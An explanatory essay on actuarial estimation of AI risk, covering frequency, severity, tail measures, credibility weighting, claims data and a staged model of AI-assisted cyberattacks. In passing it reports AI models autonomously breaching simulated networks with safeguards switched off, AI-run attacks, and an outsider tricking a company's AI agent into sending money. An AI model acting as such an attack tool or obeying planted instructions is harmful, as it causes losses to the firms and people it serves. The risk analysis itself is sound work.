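# Actuarial methods for estimating AI risk, including cybersecurity risk

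## What an actuarial risk estimate contains

Actuaries estimate what uncertain events will cost, or "put a price tag on risk", as the American Academy of Actuaries writes in *What's an actuary?* The Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to American occupations lists among their duties estimating the probability and likely economic cost of a death, an accident or a natural disaster, and calculating how much cash an insurer needs to pay claims. Most actuaries work for insurance companies. Some help other businesses decide how much risk to take, and some work for governments, where they may examine the rates insurers charge.

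Losses from AI fall mostly under property and casualty insurance, which covers damage to property and liability to other people. An estimate of such a loss is usually a dollar figure. It depends on a unit of risk, a rate, a range of possible loss sizes and a decision about which losses to count. Two competent people who make these choices differently can report figures for the same risk that differ by a factor of twenty.

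### Exposure, frequency and severity

Exposure measures how much is at risk. Werner and Modlin's textbook on setting insurance rates uses one house insured for one year as the unit for homeowners' insurance, and annual payroll in hundreds of dollars for US workers' compensation. For cyberattacks, a natural unit is one firm insured for one year. The unit is harder to choose for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A company may run three agents or three thousand, so the number of agents, or of actions they take, probably tracks the risk better than the number of companies.

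Frequency is the expected number of loss events in a period, usually a year, and actuaries normally state it per unit of exposure. Severity is the size of the loss from one event. Strictly, it is a probability distribution, though people often quote only the average. In Werner and Modlin's example, 2,000,000 insured units produce 100,000 claims, so the frequency is 5%. The claims total $300 million, so the average severity is $3,000. Multiplying the two gives $150 per unit, which insurers call the pure premium. It covers the cost of losses but not the insurer's expenses or profit.

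This multiplication always works with past data, because the number of claims cancels out. Forecasters, however, estimate frequency and severity separately, and the product equals the expected annual loss (the average loss per year over all possible outcomes) only when the two are independent. Suppose half of all years bring one loss of $1 million and the other half bring three losses of $3 million each. The average year has two losses, and averaging the two kinds of year gives a severity of $2 million, so the product is $4 million a year. The true average is $5 million, because the years with more losses also have larger ones. AI could easily produce that pattern if the same tools let attackers strike more often and do more damage each time.

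Past costs matter here only so far as they help predict future ones. Werner and Modlin tell actuaries to adjust past costs for inflation, changes in the law and changes in the mix of business. When a group has little data of its own, actuaries also use broader evidence and give the group's data a partial weight, which they call credibility.

### Average years and bad years

If a firm has a 2% chance each year of losing $500,000 to a cyberattack, and never suffers two such losses in one year, its expected annual loss is 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000. In most years it loses nothing, and in the others it loses $500,000, fifty times the expected loss. If it had set aside only $10,000, that loss would leave it $490,000 short.

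Actuaries also describe the bad years. The usual measure is the 1-in-200-year loss, also called the 99.5% value at risk. A firm or insurer has a 0.5% chance of exceeding this loss in a given year. The measure comes from insurance regulation. Tsanakas explains in *Insurance solvency under parameter uncertainty* that insurers must hold enough capital to make insolvency over a fixed period very unlikely, for example a chance of at most 0.5% in one year. Despite its name, a 1-in-200-year loss can recur within 200 years. If the odds stay the same, the chance of exceeding it at least once in a decade is about 5%.

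For the firm above, no amount has exactly a 0.5% chance of being too small to cover the loss, so the example needs the stricter definition, which is the smallest amount *x* for which the chance of losing more than *x* is 0.5% or less. For any amount from zero to just under $500,000, the chance of losing more is 2%, which is too high. The chance of losing more than $500,000 is zero. The 1-in-200-year loss is therefore $500,000, while the expected loss is $10,000.

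Tail value at risk is the average loss over the worst 0.5% of outcomes. (For a general level *q*, it is the average of the value at risk over all levels from *q* to 1.) Here it is also $500,000, because every outcome in that worst slice is the same. The measures come apart when losses vary in size or become rarer. All of the firms below have the same expected annual loss:

| Possible losses in a year | Expected annual loss | 1-in-200-year loss | Tail value at risk |
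|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of $500,000 | $10,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 1.8% chance of $100,000; 0.2% chance of $4.1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1.7 million |
| 0.4% chance of $2.5 million | $10,000 | $0 | $2 million |

The second firm has a crude version of a heavy tail, a severity distribution in which a few extreme losses make up much of the total. Its 1-in-200-year loss looks better than the first firm's, although it could lose eight times as much. The problem is worse in the last row, where value at risk misses the loss entirely because its 0.4% chance is rarer than one in 200. Anyone worried about rare disasters should want tail value at risk as well, but it depends on losses beyond the threshold, where data are scarcest.

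### Random variation and ignorance

So far the example has treated the 2% as known. Even then the outcome is uncertain, as it is with fair dice, and actuaries call this process risk. The 2% is itself an estimate and may be wrong, which is called parameter risk. The International Actuarial Association's *Risk and Uncertainty* (2017) adds model risk, the chance that the form of the calculation is wrong, for instance because it treats firms as independent when one software flaw could hit them all.

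An insurer can shrink the first uncertainty by selling more policies. Suppose it covers 10,000 firms like the first one, with independent losses. It expects 200 losses costing $100 million in total. In a 1-in-200 year it would see about 237 losses, nearly 20% more. With a million firms, a 1-in-200 year would bring only about 2% more losses than expected.

Now suppose the insurer is unsure of the rate and thinks the true chance is either 1% or 3%, with equal odds. For a single firm in a single year, the overall chance is still 2%. For 10,000 firms, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the 1-in-200 year now brings about 340 losses, 70% more than expected. With a million firms, losses in such a year are still about 52% above expected. Adding policies barely helps, because if the rate is wrong, it is wrong for every policy at once. *A Note on Parameter Risk* (Venter and Sahasrabuddhe,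 2015) makes the general point that parameter risk, unlike process risk, does not diversify across a large volume of independent exposures.

The single figure of $100 million is also no longer very useful, because the insurer will probably pay close to either $50 million or $150 million. *Introduction to Capital Modeling and Portfolio Management*, a monograph from the Casualty Actuarial Society, recommends models mainly for the range of outcomes they can show, and here most of the information is in that range.

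If the risk were stable, one year of data would resolve this uncertainty, because the insurer would have counted either roughly 100 losses or roughly 300. AI risk is harder to estimate because the rate can change before enough data accumulates. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 80 reported attacks for 2025 in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. If reports arrived independently at a steady 80 a year, chance would typically move the annual count by about nine, so chance does not explain the increase. But the tracker counts published reports, so the increase could reflect more attacks, more attention from investigators or both, and an insurer would set quite different prices depending on the cause.

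The abilities of attackers' tools changed a great deal over the same year. On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network had no deliberately planted way in. In April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The fastest run cost about $50. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a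 head start. Outside the laboratory, Google's threat researchers reported in November that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack, with tools that were fast but left noisy traces (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

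Safeguards on the public versions of such models may delay attackers for less time than they seem to. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that in June the heads of the British, American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". An insurance policy typically runs for a year, so the rate an actuary uses to price it may be outdated before the policy ends.

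The old data still has some value. According to Martin, the British agency also said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If so, past claims still help show which firms are vulnerable and what a break-in costs them. The past frequency of break-ins looks least trustworthy as a guide. Data on AI losses more broadly is already poor. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note that there is little data on harm that can be tied directly to the use of AI, which makes it hard to check any model against events.

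### Three kinds of AI loss

Insurers know more about some kinds of AI loss than others. In an AI-assisted attack, a person intends harm and AI makes the attack cheaper, faster or more likely to work. The damage is mostly familiar, such as stolen data or halted business, so insurers can start from their records of ordinary cyberattacks. They have difficulty telling which attacks were AI-assisted. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that it can be hard to prove AI had any part in an attack or in writing the malicious software. Of the 289 cases on the *AI Hacking Incidents* list, AI only assisted a human attacker in 197 and ran the attack on its own in 25.

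Deployed AI systems also cause losses without an attacker. Courts have fined law firms for citing cases that an AI had invented. In 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million, as EconoFact recounts. Smaller errors can spread from one system to another. In Drabik's interview *Insurance for AI?*, Karthik Ramakrishnan, the founder of the AI insurance company Armilla AI, imagines a system that adds a zero to a $10,000 insurance claim and passes the $100,000 figure to other AI systems, which act on it. Ramakrishnan sells insurance against such errors and so has a reason to stress them, but the mechanism is plausible enough. The frequency of these losses is easier to estimate than that of attacks, because no attacker is adapting to the defences. A company can run its system thousands of times on realistic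 tasks and count the errors, which gives a usable frequency if the tests resemble real use. Severity is harder to estimate, since the same error might cost nothing in one office and lead to a lawsuit in another.

Catastrophes without precedent have no claims record. Experts warn, for example, that AI could help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 58*, which guides actuaries in the United States, calls this an emerging risk, meaning one that is new or evolving and may be hard to measure because no one has experienced it before. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on their rate. But an upper limit is much less informative than an estimate, and this one is based on years before the newest models existed.

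These groups overlap. If an outsider tricks a company's AI agent into sending money, the loss involves both an attack and a system failure, so an estimator who models the groups separately must avoid counting it twice. Some costs fit none of the groups. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in 2025 arose from how the company obtained training data, not from an attack or malfunction, but a similar claim could still reach a liability insurer.

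### What to count

Werner and Modlin use "loss" to mean the compensation that the insurer pays or owes under the policy. Murray and colleagues, who model cyberattacks for AI developers and regulators, count economic damage in US dollars, whoever bears it. The two amounts can differ greatly. Suppose 10,000 firms each face the 2% chance of a $500,000 loss, and 3,000 of them hold a policy that covers losses above the first $50,000, up to a maximum payment of $300,000. Each insured loss then costs the insurer $300,000. The economic damage averages $100 million a year, and the insured claims average $18 million.

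Another choice is whether to count all losses or only those that AI adds. Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline risk, the risk if attackers made little or no use of AI, and then the uplift, the change that access to AI causes. If the baseline chance in the example were 1.5%, AI would account for half a percentage point of the 2%:

| What the estimate counts | Expected annual total |
|---|---|
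| All economic damage | $100 million |
| Economic damage that AI adds | $25 million |
| All insured claims | $18 million |
| Insured claims that AI adds | $4.5 million |

Every row describes the same 10,000 firms in the same year, so a headline could accurately report any of them. The uplift is the difference between two estimates, and an error in either changes the uplift by the same amount. One of them, the baseline, describes conditions that no longer exist. If the true baseline were 1.8%, the damage AI adds would fall from $25 million to $10 million, a drop of 60%, even though firms' actual losses would be the same.

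An estimate also depends on the period it covers. A 1-in-200 event is different from a 1-in-200 year. If four separate events happen each year, a loss that only one event in 200 exceeds will occur about once every fifty years. The annual total can also be large even if no single event is. And one event can produce hundreds of claims when many firms depend on the same software, which insurers call accumulation. According to *Introduction to Capital Modeling and Portfolio Management*, most regulatory capital models cover only the year ahead, so they leave out some of the uncertainty in claims that take longer to settle, which may well include lawsuits over AI. Werner and Modlin rightly advise documenting which claims and losses went into the calculation.

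### Who needs the estimate

An insurer needs an estimate of insured claims. It uses the expected annual loss to set a premium, and the 1-in-200-year loss of its whole portfolio to decide how much capital to hold. Whether AI helped the attacker hardly matters for most cyber policies, since the claim costs the same either way. It matters when the insurer wants to exclude AI losses from a policy or predict how fast claims will grow.

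A company deciding whether to release an AI model needs to estimate the uplift and the damage to everyone, including uninsured people. Murray and colleagues criticize developers' safety frameworks for limiting what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk, without measuring the risk. They want developers to be able to say, for example, that if a model scores above some level on a given test, then with 90% confidence the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. A developer could compare that estimate with a risk threshold, which is a stated level of expected harm, or probability of harm, above which it won't go ahead. It could also see which step of an attack contributes most to the risk and put its safeguards there.

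Insurance regulators want to know whether premiums are reasonable and whether the insurer could survive a very bad year. AI regulators need a threshold they can enforce and estimates that different developers have made in the same way. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI regulators can't use an insurer's estimate, even a sound one, because the insurer's loss on a policy stops at the policy limit, and the policyholder or the public bears any damage beyond it.

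## Estimating frequency and severity from past cyber losses

Cyber insurers keep some of the best records of what attacks cost, because policyholders must report a loss and document its size to be paid. An actuary corrects those records for missing reports, fits one distribution to the number of losses and another to their size, and decides how much to trust the result for a particular group of firms. AI complicates this work because claim files seldom show whether it was involved.

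### What recent claims show

Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) draws on claims from more than 110,000 cyber policyholders. Woods (2026), in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, reports that the overall frequency of Coalition's claims stayed fairly stable from 2022 through 2025. Claims for business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into an email inbox, became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods sees growing evidence that AI contributed, since it can now write phishing messages, steal passwords and search inboxes, work that once took a criminal hours.

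Allianz Commercial (2025) counted about 300 cyber claims in the first half of 2025, and frequency was also flat. Severity fell by more than half, and claims above €1 million became about 30% less frequent. Neither insurer's totals show a surge in AI losses up to 2025, but totals can hide one. If email compromise made up a third of all claims, a 30% rise in it would add only 10% to the total, and a modest fall in ransomware could cancel that out. It therefore makes sense to split claims by type of attack before fitting a model. The flat period may also be over, as Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that businesses are notifying more incidents.

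*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) describes the insurance contract as a clipping function, which hides losses below the deductible and the size of any loss above the limit. An actuary can allow for this when fitting a severity distribution. A claim that hit a $10 million limit should count as "at least $10 million", so it contributes the probability of exceeding that amount to the likelihood, instead of the probability of equalling it. Treating the loss as exactly $10 million would make the tail look thinner than it is.

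### Missing and late reports

Claims data for a recent year are incomplete because some victims haven't discovered the attack yet and others haven't told their insurer. Actuaries correct for this delay by looking at what share of claims had arrived by the same point in earlier years. Suppose an insurer has received 120 claims for 2026 by the end of December, and in earlier years it had received 60% of the eventual claims by then. Dividing 120 by 0.6 gives an estimate of 200 claims. This assumes that claims are reported as quickly as before. If only half have been reported so far, the total will be 240.

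The assumption may not hold in late 2026. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) describes a shortage of specialists who investigate break-ins. A victim without an investigator will probably learn the cause late or never. Employees may also not report infections. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal says that someone infected through a fake job interview can't report it without admitting to looking for another job.

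Losses that nobody reports need a different correction. An insurer can ignore them when pricing its own policies because it won't pay for them, but an estimate of total economic damage has to include them. One method, borrowed from counting wild animals, compares two lists of attacks. If a police list holds 120 attacks, an industry list holds 80, and 30 appear on both, then the police list includes 37.5% of the attacks on the industry list. Assuming it includes the same share of all attacks, the estimated total is 120/0.375, or 320. This works only if the lists are independent. Large attacks tend to appear on both, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

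### Fitting the number of losses

The simplest count model is the Poisson distribution, which applies when losses arrive independently at a constant average rate λ. The chance of exactly *n* losses in a year is e^(−λ) λ^n / n!, and the variance of the count equals its mean. When the variance exceeds the mean, the negative binomial distribution is more suitable. It arises when the rate varies from year to year according to a gamma distribution. Its variance is μ + μ²/r, where μ is the mean and a smaller *r* means a less stable rate.

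Suppose an insurer counts 12, 7, 21, 9 and 26 claims over five years. The mean is 15 and the sample variance is 66.5, more than four times what a Poisson model predicts. If the claim rate were constant, a variance this large would occur by chance in only about one in 700 five-year samples. Fitting a negative binomial model to the mean and variance gives *r* = 15²/(66.5 − 15), or about 4.4. The 1-in-200-year count is then 43 claims. The Poisson model gives 26, which this insurer reached in one of its five years. Five years of data are too few to estimate *r* precisely, and a steady trend would also inflate the variance, so the actuary should remove any trend first.

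The extra variation is less of a problem for some natural hazards. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) tested event counts for floods, bushfires, hail and two other hazards and found ratios of variance to mean between 0.97 and 1.14, close enough to 1 to keep the Poisson model. Cyber claims cluster because of accumulation, where one event causes many claims. Henderson and colleagues traced more than 5,000 claims to just over 150 events. It is therefore safer to count the events and model the number of claims per event separately.

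### Fitting the size of losses

Most cyber claims are modest. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, often describes these claims well enough but can badly understate the largest losses. Actuaries therefore choose a threshold *u* and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above it. Under this distribution, the probability that such a loss exceeds *u* by more than *y* is (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the probability falls. The tail index α is 1/ξ, and a lower index means a heavier tail. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) cites several models that combine a distribution for losses below the threshold with one for losses above it.

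Choosing the threshold takes judgement. If it is too low, ordinary losses distort the estimate of the tail, and if it is too high, few losses remain to fit. Analysts often plot the average amount by which losses above each candidate threshold exceed it. Above a suitable threshold, the plot should be roughly a straight line.

Suppose a file of 1,000 claims has a median of $60,000, and 50 claims exceed $1 million. A lognormal curve can match both facts, and so can a lognormal body with a Pareto tail of index 1.25. They disagree about larger losses:

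| Size of loss | Chance per claim, lognormal throughout | Chance per claim, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Above $10 million | 1 in 720 | 1 in 360 |
| Above $100 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 6,300 |

In 1,000 claims, the lognormal model predicts one or two losses above $10 million and the Pareto model predicts about three, so it is hard to tell from the claims which model is right. Standard scores of fit don't help much either. The lognormal beat the Pareto on such a score for catastrophe losses in the climate study, but the score measures fit across the whole distribution and usually depends mostly on ordinary losses.

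### Why the tail index matters

If losses follow a pure Pareto distribution with minimum *m* and index α, the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is (m/x)^α. Integrating that probability from *m* upward and adding *m* gives a mean of αm/(α − 1). With a $1 million minimum, the mean is $11 million when α is 1.1 and $4.3 million when α is 1.3. When α is 1 or less, the integral diverges and the mean is infinite, so the average of recorded losses would keep rising as more came in.

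With a tail index of 1.1, half of the $11 million mean comes from losses above $1 billion, but only one loss in 2,000 is that large. An insurer with 500 losses on file probably has none that large, so the average of those losses is probably much too low.

The tail index is hard to estimate. Its standard error is about α/√n for *n* losses in the tail. With 50 losses and an estimate of 1.2, the 95% range for the index runs from roughly 0.87 to 1.53, which implies a mean loss anywhere from $2.9 million to infinity. Distinguishing an index of 1.1 from one of 1.3 with reasonable confidence would take nearly 600 tail losses.

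A policy limit protects the insurer from most of this uncertainty. If the policy pays at most $10 million per loss, the average payment is $3.1 million at an index of 1.1 and $2.7 million at 1.3. Even at 0.8, where the uncapped mean is infinite, the average payment is only $3.9 million. An estimate of total damage has no such cap, so the tail index may be its most important input.

Henderson and colleagues tested how heavy the tail is for cyber events that hit several organisations at once. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and losses with a shared cause, then checked samples by hand. The model had misclassified four of 300 claims it had linked to events. Full dollar losses weren't available, so the researchers ranked events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in the data from each year. All four of the period's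 known catastrophes, including the Change Healthcare attack and CrowdStrike's faulty update, ranked in the top ten.

They found that a power law, the form a Pareto tail takes, was plausible. Each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times less likely, which implies a tail index between 0.70 and 0.85 (the base-10 logarithms of 5 and 7). Taken literally, a tail index below 1 means that the mean is infinite. In reality, the number of organisations in the world limits the number of victims, so the mean is finite but depends heavily on the size at which that limit takes effect.

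They extrapolate to an event 100 times the largest of 2020–2024, expect one roughly every 206 years, and estimate the damage at $100 billion to $250 billion. The interval is about what we get if the largest event in five years recurs about every five years and each tenfold increase in size makes events 6.4 times rarer (5 × 6.4 × 6.4 ≈ 205). The assumptions are less certain than the arithmetic. Their test can fail to rule out a power law even when other curves fit as well or better. If the loss per victim grows with the size of the event, the tail in dollars is even heavier than the tail in victims. A five-year record from before the newest AI models is also weak evidence for a 200-year forecast.

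### Credibility

Actuaries can calculate how much weight, or credibility, to give a group's own claims record. Let *X* be the group's observed claim rate over *n* firm-years and *m* the broader average. The estimated claim rate is *ZX* + (1 − *Z*)*m*, where *Z* is the credibility to be calculated.

Suppose true rates vary between groups with variance *a*, and single firm-years vary randomly around their group's true rate with variance *v*. As an estimate of a group's true rate, the rate observed over *n* firm-years has error variance v/n, and the broader average has error variance *a*. A blend that gives weight *Z* to the observed rate has expected squared error Z²v/n + (1 − Z)²a. This is smallest when Z = a/(a + v/n), or equivalently Z = n/(n + k) with k = v/a. *Z* therefore rises with more data and with larger real differences between groups.

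With 600 firm-years and *k* = 900, *Z* is 600/1,500, or 0.4. If the group's observed claim rate is 3% and the prior is 1.5%, the estimate is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1.5%, or 2.1%. A *k* of 900 implies that true rates typically differ between groups by about 0.4 percentage points. If they differed by twice as much, *k* would be about 225 and the estimate would be 2.6%. If AI has raised the claim rate everywhere since the insurer calculated the 1.5% prior, the formula pulls the estimate toward an outdated number.

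### Driverless taxis in new cities

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies credibility weighting to Waymo's driverless taxis. An insurer sometimes has to set a rate for a city where the cars have never driven, much as it might for a familiar AI agent put to a new use. Jang counted 648 crashes reported to the US road safety regulator from June 2025 to April 2026, and estimated from Waymo's published mileage that the cars had driven 116 million miles in four cities, an average of 5.59 crashes per million miles.

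| City | Own crash rate per million miles | Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights imply a *k* of about 56 million miles. Austin has the worst record but only 7 million miles of data, so the formula moves its rate most of the way to the average.

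Jang then built a model that predicts a new city's crashes by giving more weight to data from cities with similar road layout, pedestrian traffic and past crashes by human drivers. Jang left out each city in turn, predicted its crashes from the other three, and scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual count. A model with one rate for every city scored −133, while models that let cities differ scored between about −28 and −30, where closer to zero is better. Accounting for similarity between cities made no clear difference, since the model that ignored it scored −28.2 and the new one −30.2, a gap within the noise. Simulations suggested that about twelve cities would be enough to detect a benefit over a cruder measure of similarity, if the benefit exists.

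Jang describes the result as partial pooling beating no pooling, but the model that lost pooled everything. Phoenix, which has by far the lowest crash rate, accounts for more than three quarters of the performance gap between the models. The better models probably won mainly because they gave wider forecasts, which allow for a new city to differ from the old ones. The result is still useful to an insurer because it shows how badly a narrow forecast based on the average across cities can fail in a new one.

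The forecasts for new cities look too low. The median predictions are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, all far below the 2.90 in Phoenix, the safest city in the data. This is probably because the paper's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version behind about 99% of the records, that effect multiplies the rate by about six. Including it would raise the medians to roughly four to seven, in line with the existing cities. The paper's ranges are also very wide, from 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. An insurer would also need claim rates rather than crash rates. Reports to the regulator include crashes that were someone else's fault, and Jang cites a liability claim rate of only about 0.43 per million miles.

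### Whether AI caused the loss

Estimating uplift from past losses requires deciding which losses AI contributed to. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that most insurers can't yet track AI-driven claims, which are recorded under cyber, directors' liability or product liability. AI's part is also hard to prove in business decisions and operational failures, which Allianz's *AI Risk* puts in the same "grey area" as cyberattacks.

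The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is hard to classify, even though Binance investigated it and published a report. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool in June, which gave the attackers information about colleagues. In September, a fake employer interviewed another engineer and sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, before moving on to others.

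People began blaming AI before these details were public. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) appeared on 30 October, four days before Binance published its findings. Asked about the theft, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack, but inferred from its speed that the hackers used AI to improve their methods. Segal disagreed, arguing that the novelty was the attackers' exploitation of the victim's AI and that none of the other steps "required a model".

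Segal's reading fits the published facts best. Speed is weak evidence of AI use, since an ordinary script can empty a wallet in minutes. But attackers may use AI for steps that don't require it, and Roberts notes that these attackers destroyed log records that held clues to how they broke in. Even the known use of AI doesn't show how much it added to the expected loss. If the attackers could have reached the two developers' systems some other way, AI added little, although it was part of how this loss happened.

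The size of the loss is also open to interpretation. By 3 November, others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, leaving about $3.45 billion. Even that remainder is nearly four times the $893 million that, according to Hinton, the FBI attributes to AI-related cybercrime against Americans in all of 2025. Whether this one theft is classified as AI-related could therefore determine most of a year's estimated AI losses. I would be wary of any total that isn't reported both with and without the Binance theft.

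An estimator can report the total both ways. Insurers can reduce the problem by recording which step of an attack involved AI and how strong the evidence is.

Allianz is building a framework that tracks claims by cause across all its lines of business. It separates losses that AI causes directly, losses from legal or governance failures around AI, attacks that AI accelerates, and losses that grow because a firm depends on AI. In an example of the last category, a retailer that used AI to run its warehouses had an outage that AI did not cause, and staff had to go back to paper. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and Armilla proposed considering whether to make AI a separate risk class. This would allow AI claims to be recorded separately, but someone would still have to decide which claims to include.

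### AI incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents could help fill the gaps in claims data, but estimating frequency from them also requires a measure of exposure. Hinton cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, with no measure of exposure. The count rose 48% in 2025, but if AI use grew by more than that, incidents per use fell. EconoFact also notes that nobody collects or discloses such data in a standard way.

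Adding up the dollar amounts in the OECD's incident monitor can give a misleading estimate of losses from AI, as three entries show. *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* combines more than $600 million of thefts from several companies into one entry. *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) concerns a flaw that an AI reviewer missed, not one that AI created or exploited. *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) has the largest sum of the three, $10.53 billion, but this is the value of risky funds that AI blocked, not a loss.

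Coverage is another weakness. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Zhao gave the Oxford Union that figure for the cryptocurrency industry. That is more than 1,000 hacks a year in one industry, while *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 177 AI-linked attacks across all industries for 2026. Most of the cryptocurrency hacks may have involved no AI, or nobody may have checked. A database of published reports can't show which explanation is right, so its counts are a poor basis for estimating frequency. It is more useful for finding kinds of failure that a risk model has left out, and a well-documented entry can supply a single severity figure once someone has traced it to the original accounts.

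## Modelling an AI-assisted cyberattack step by step

Past losses are a weak guide when attackers' tools change within months. An estimator can instead divide an attack into parts, estimate each part with and without AI, and multiply the parts together. Murray and colleagues set out a method for doing this in December 2025, and SaferAI, the research organisation behind it, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The expected annual loss from one kind of attack is the product of four factors:

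number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The number of actors (criminals, gangs or state units) multiplied by the average number of attempts per actor gives the volume of attacks. Multiplying that volume by the chance that an attempt succeeds gives the frequency of losses. The average severity is the average damage per successful attack.

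Suppose 100 actors each make 20 attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000. The result is 200 successful attacks and an expected loss of $40 million a year. If AI raises the number of actors to 120, attempts per actor to 25, the success rate to 15% and the damage per success to $220,000, the result is 450 successful attacks and an expected loss of $99 million a year. The expected loss is about 2.5 times as large, even though no factor rose by more than half.

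### Choosing the attacks

Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its actor, its target and its type of attack. The categories they suggest combine into 560 scenarios, far too many to model. SaferAI favoured scenarios that were realistic, historically common and different from one another. It ranked attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, and ended up with these nine:

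| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing and invoice fraud |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Organisations holding sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic |
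| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Large firms | Ransomware |
| Leading state-level hackers | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| Leading state-level hackers | Large electricity company | Sabotage |
| Top unit of a leading state | Defence contractor | Espionage |

SaferAI also required that AI be likely to make a noticeable difference to each attack. The nine are therefore not a fair sample of cyberattacks, and their average uplift probably overstates the uplift across all attacks. Adding up their risks wouldn't give total cyber risk either, because each covers only a narrow part of it.

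### Splitting an attack into stages

SaferAI takes its stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. The catalogue has 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or spreading through it. SaferAI includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Its ransomware models have no separate stage for evading defences, because the chance of success at other stages already reflects it, and counting it twice would make the attack seem less likely to succeed than it is.

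Let *s* mean that the whole attack succeeds and *sᵢ* that stage *i* succeeds. The rules of probability give P(s) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) and so on, where the bar means "given". SaferAI simplifies each term so that it depends only on the previous stage, and adds *B*, the AI's score on a test of hacking ability:

P(s) = ∏ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the terms for all stages. The simplification is exact if a stage can succeed only after every earlier stage has, because success at stage 4 then implies success at stages 1 to 3. It is only an approximation when attackers take the stages in a different order or return to one several times.

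For ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, which steals a firm's data, locks its files and demands payment, SaferAI's best guesses without AI are:

| Stage | Chance of success, given the previous stage | Attempts still going, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 600 |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 300 |
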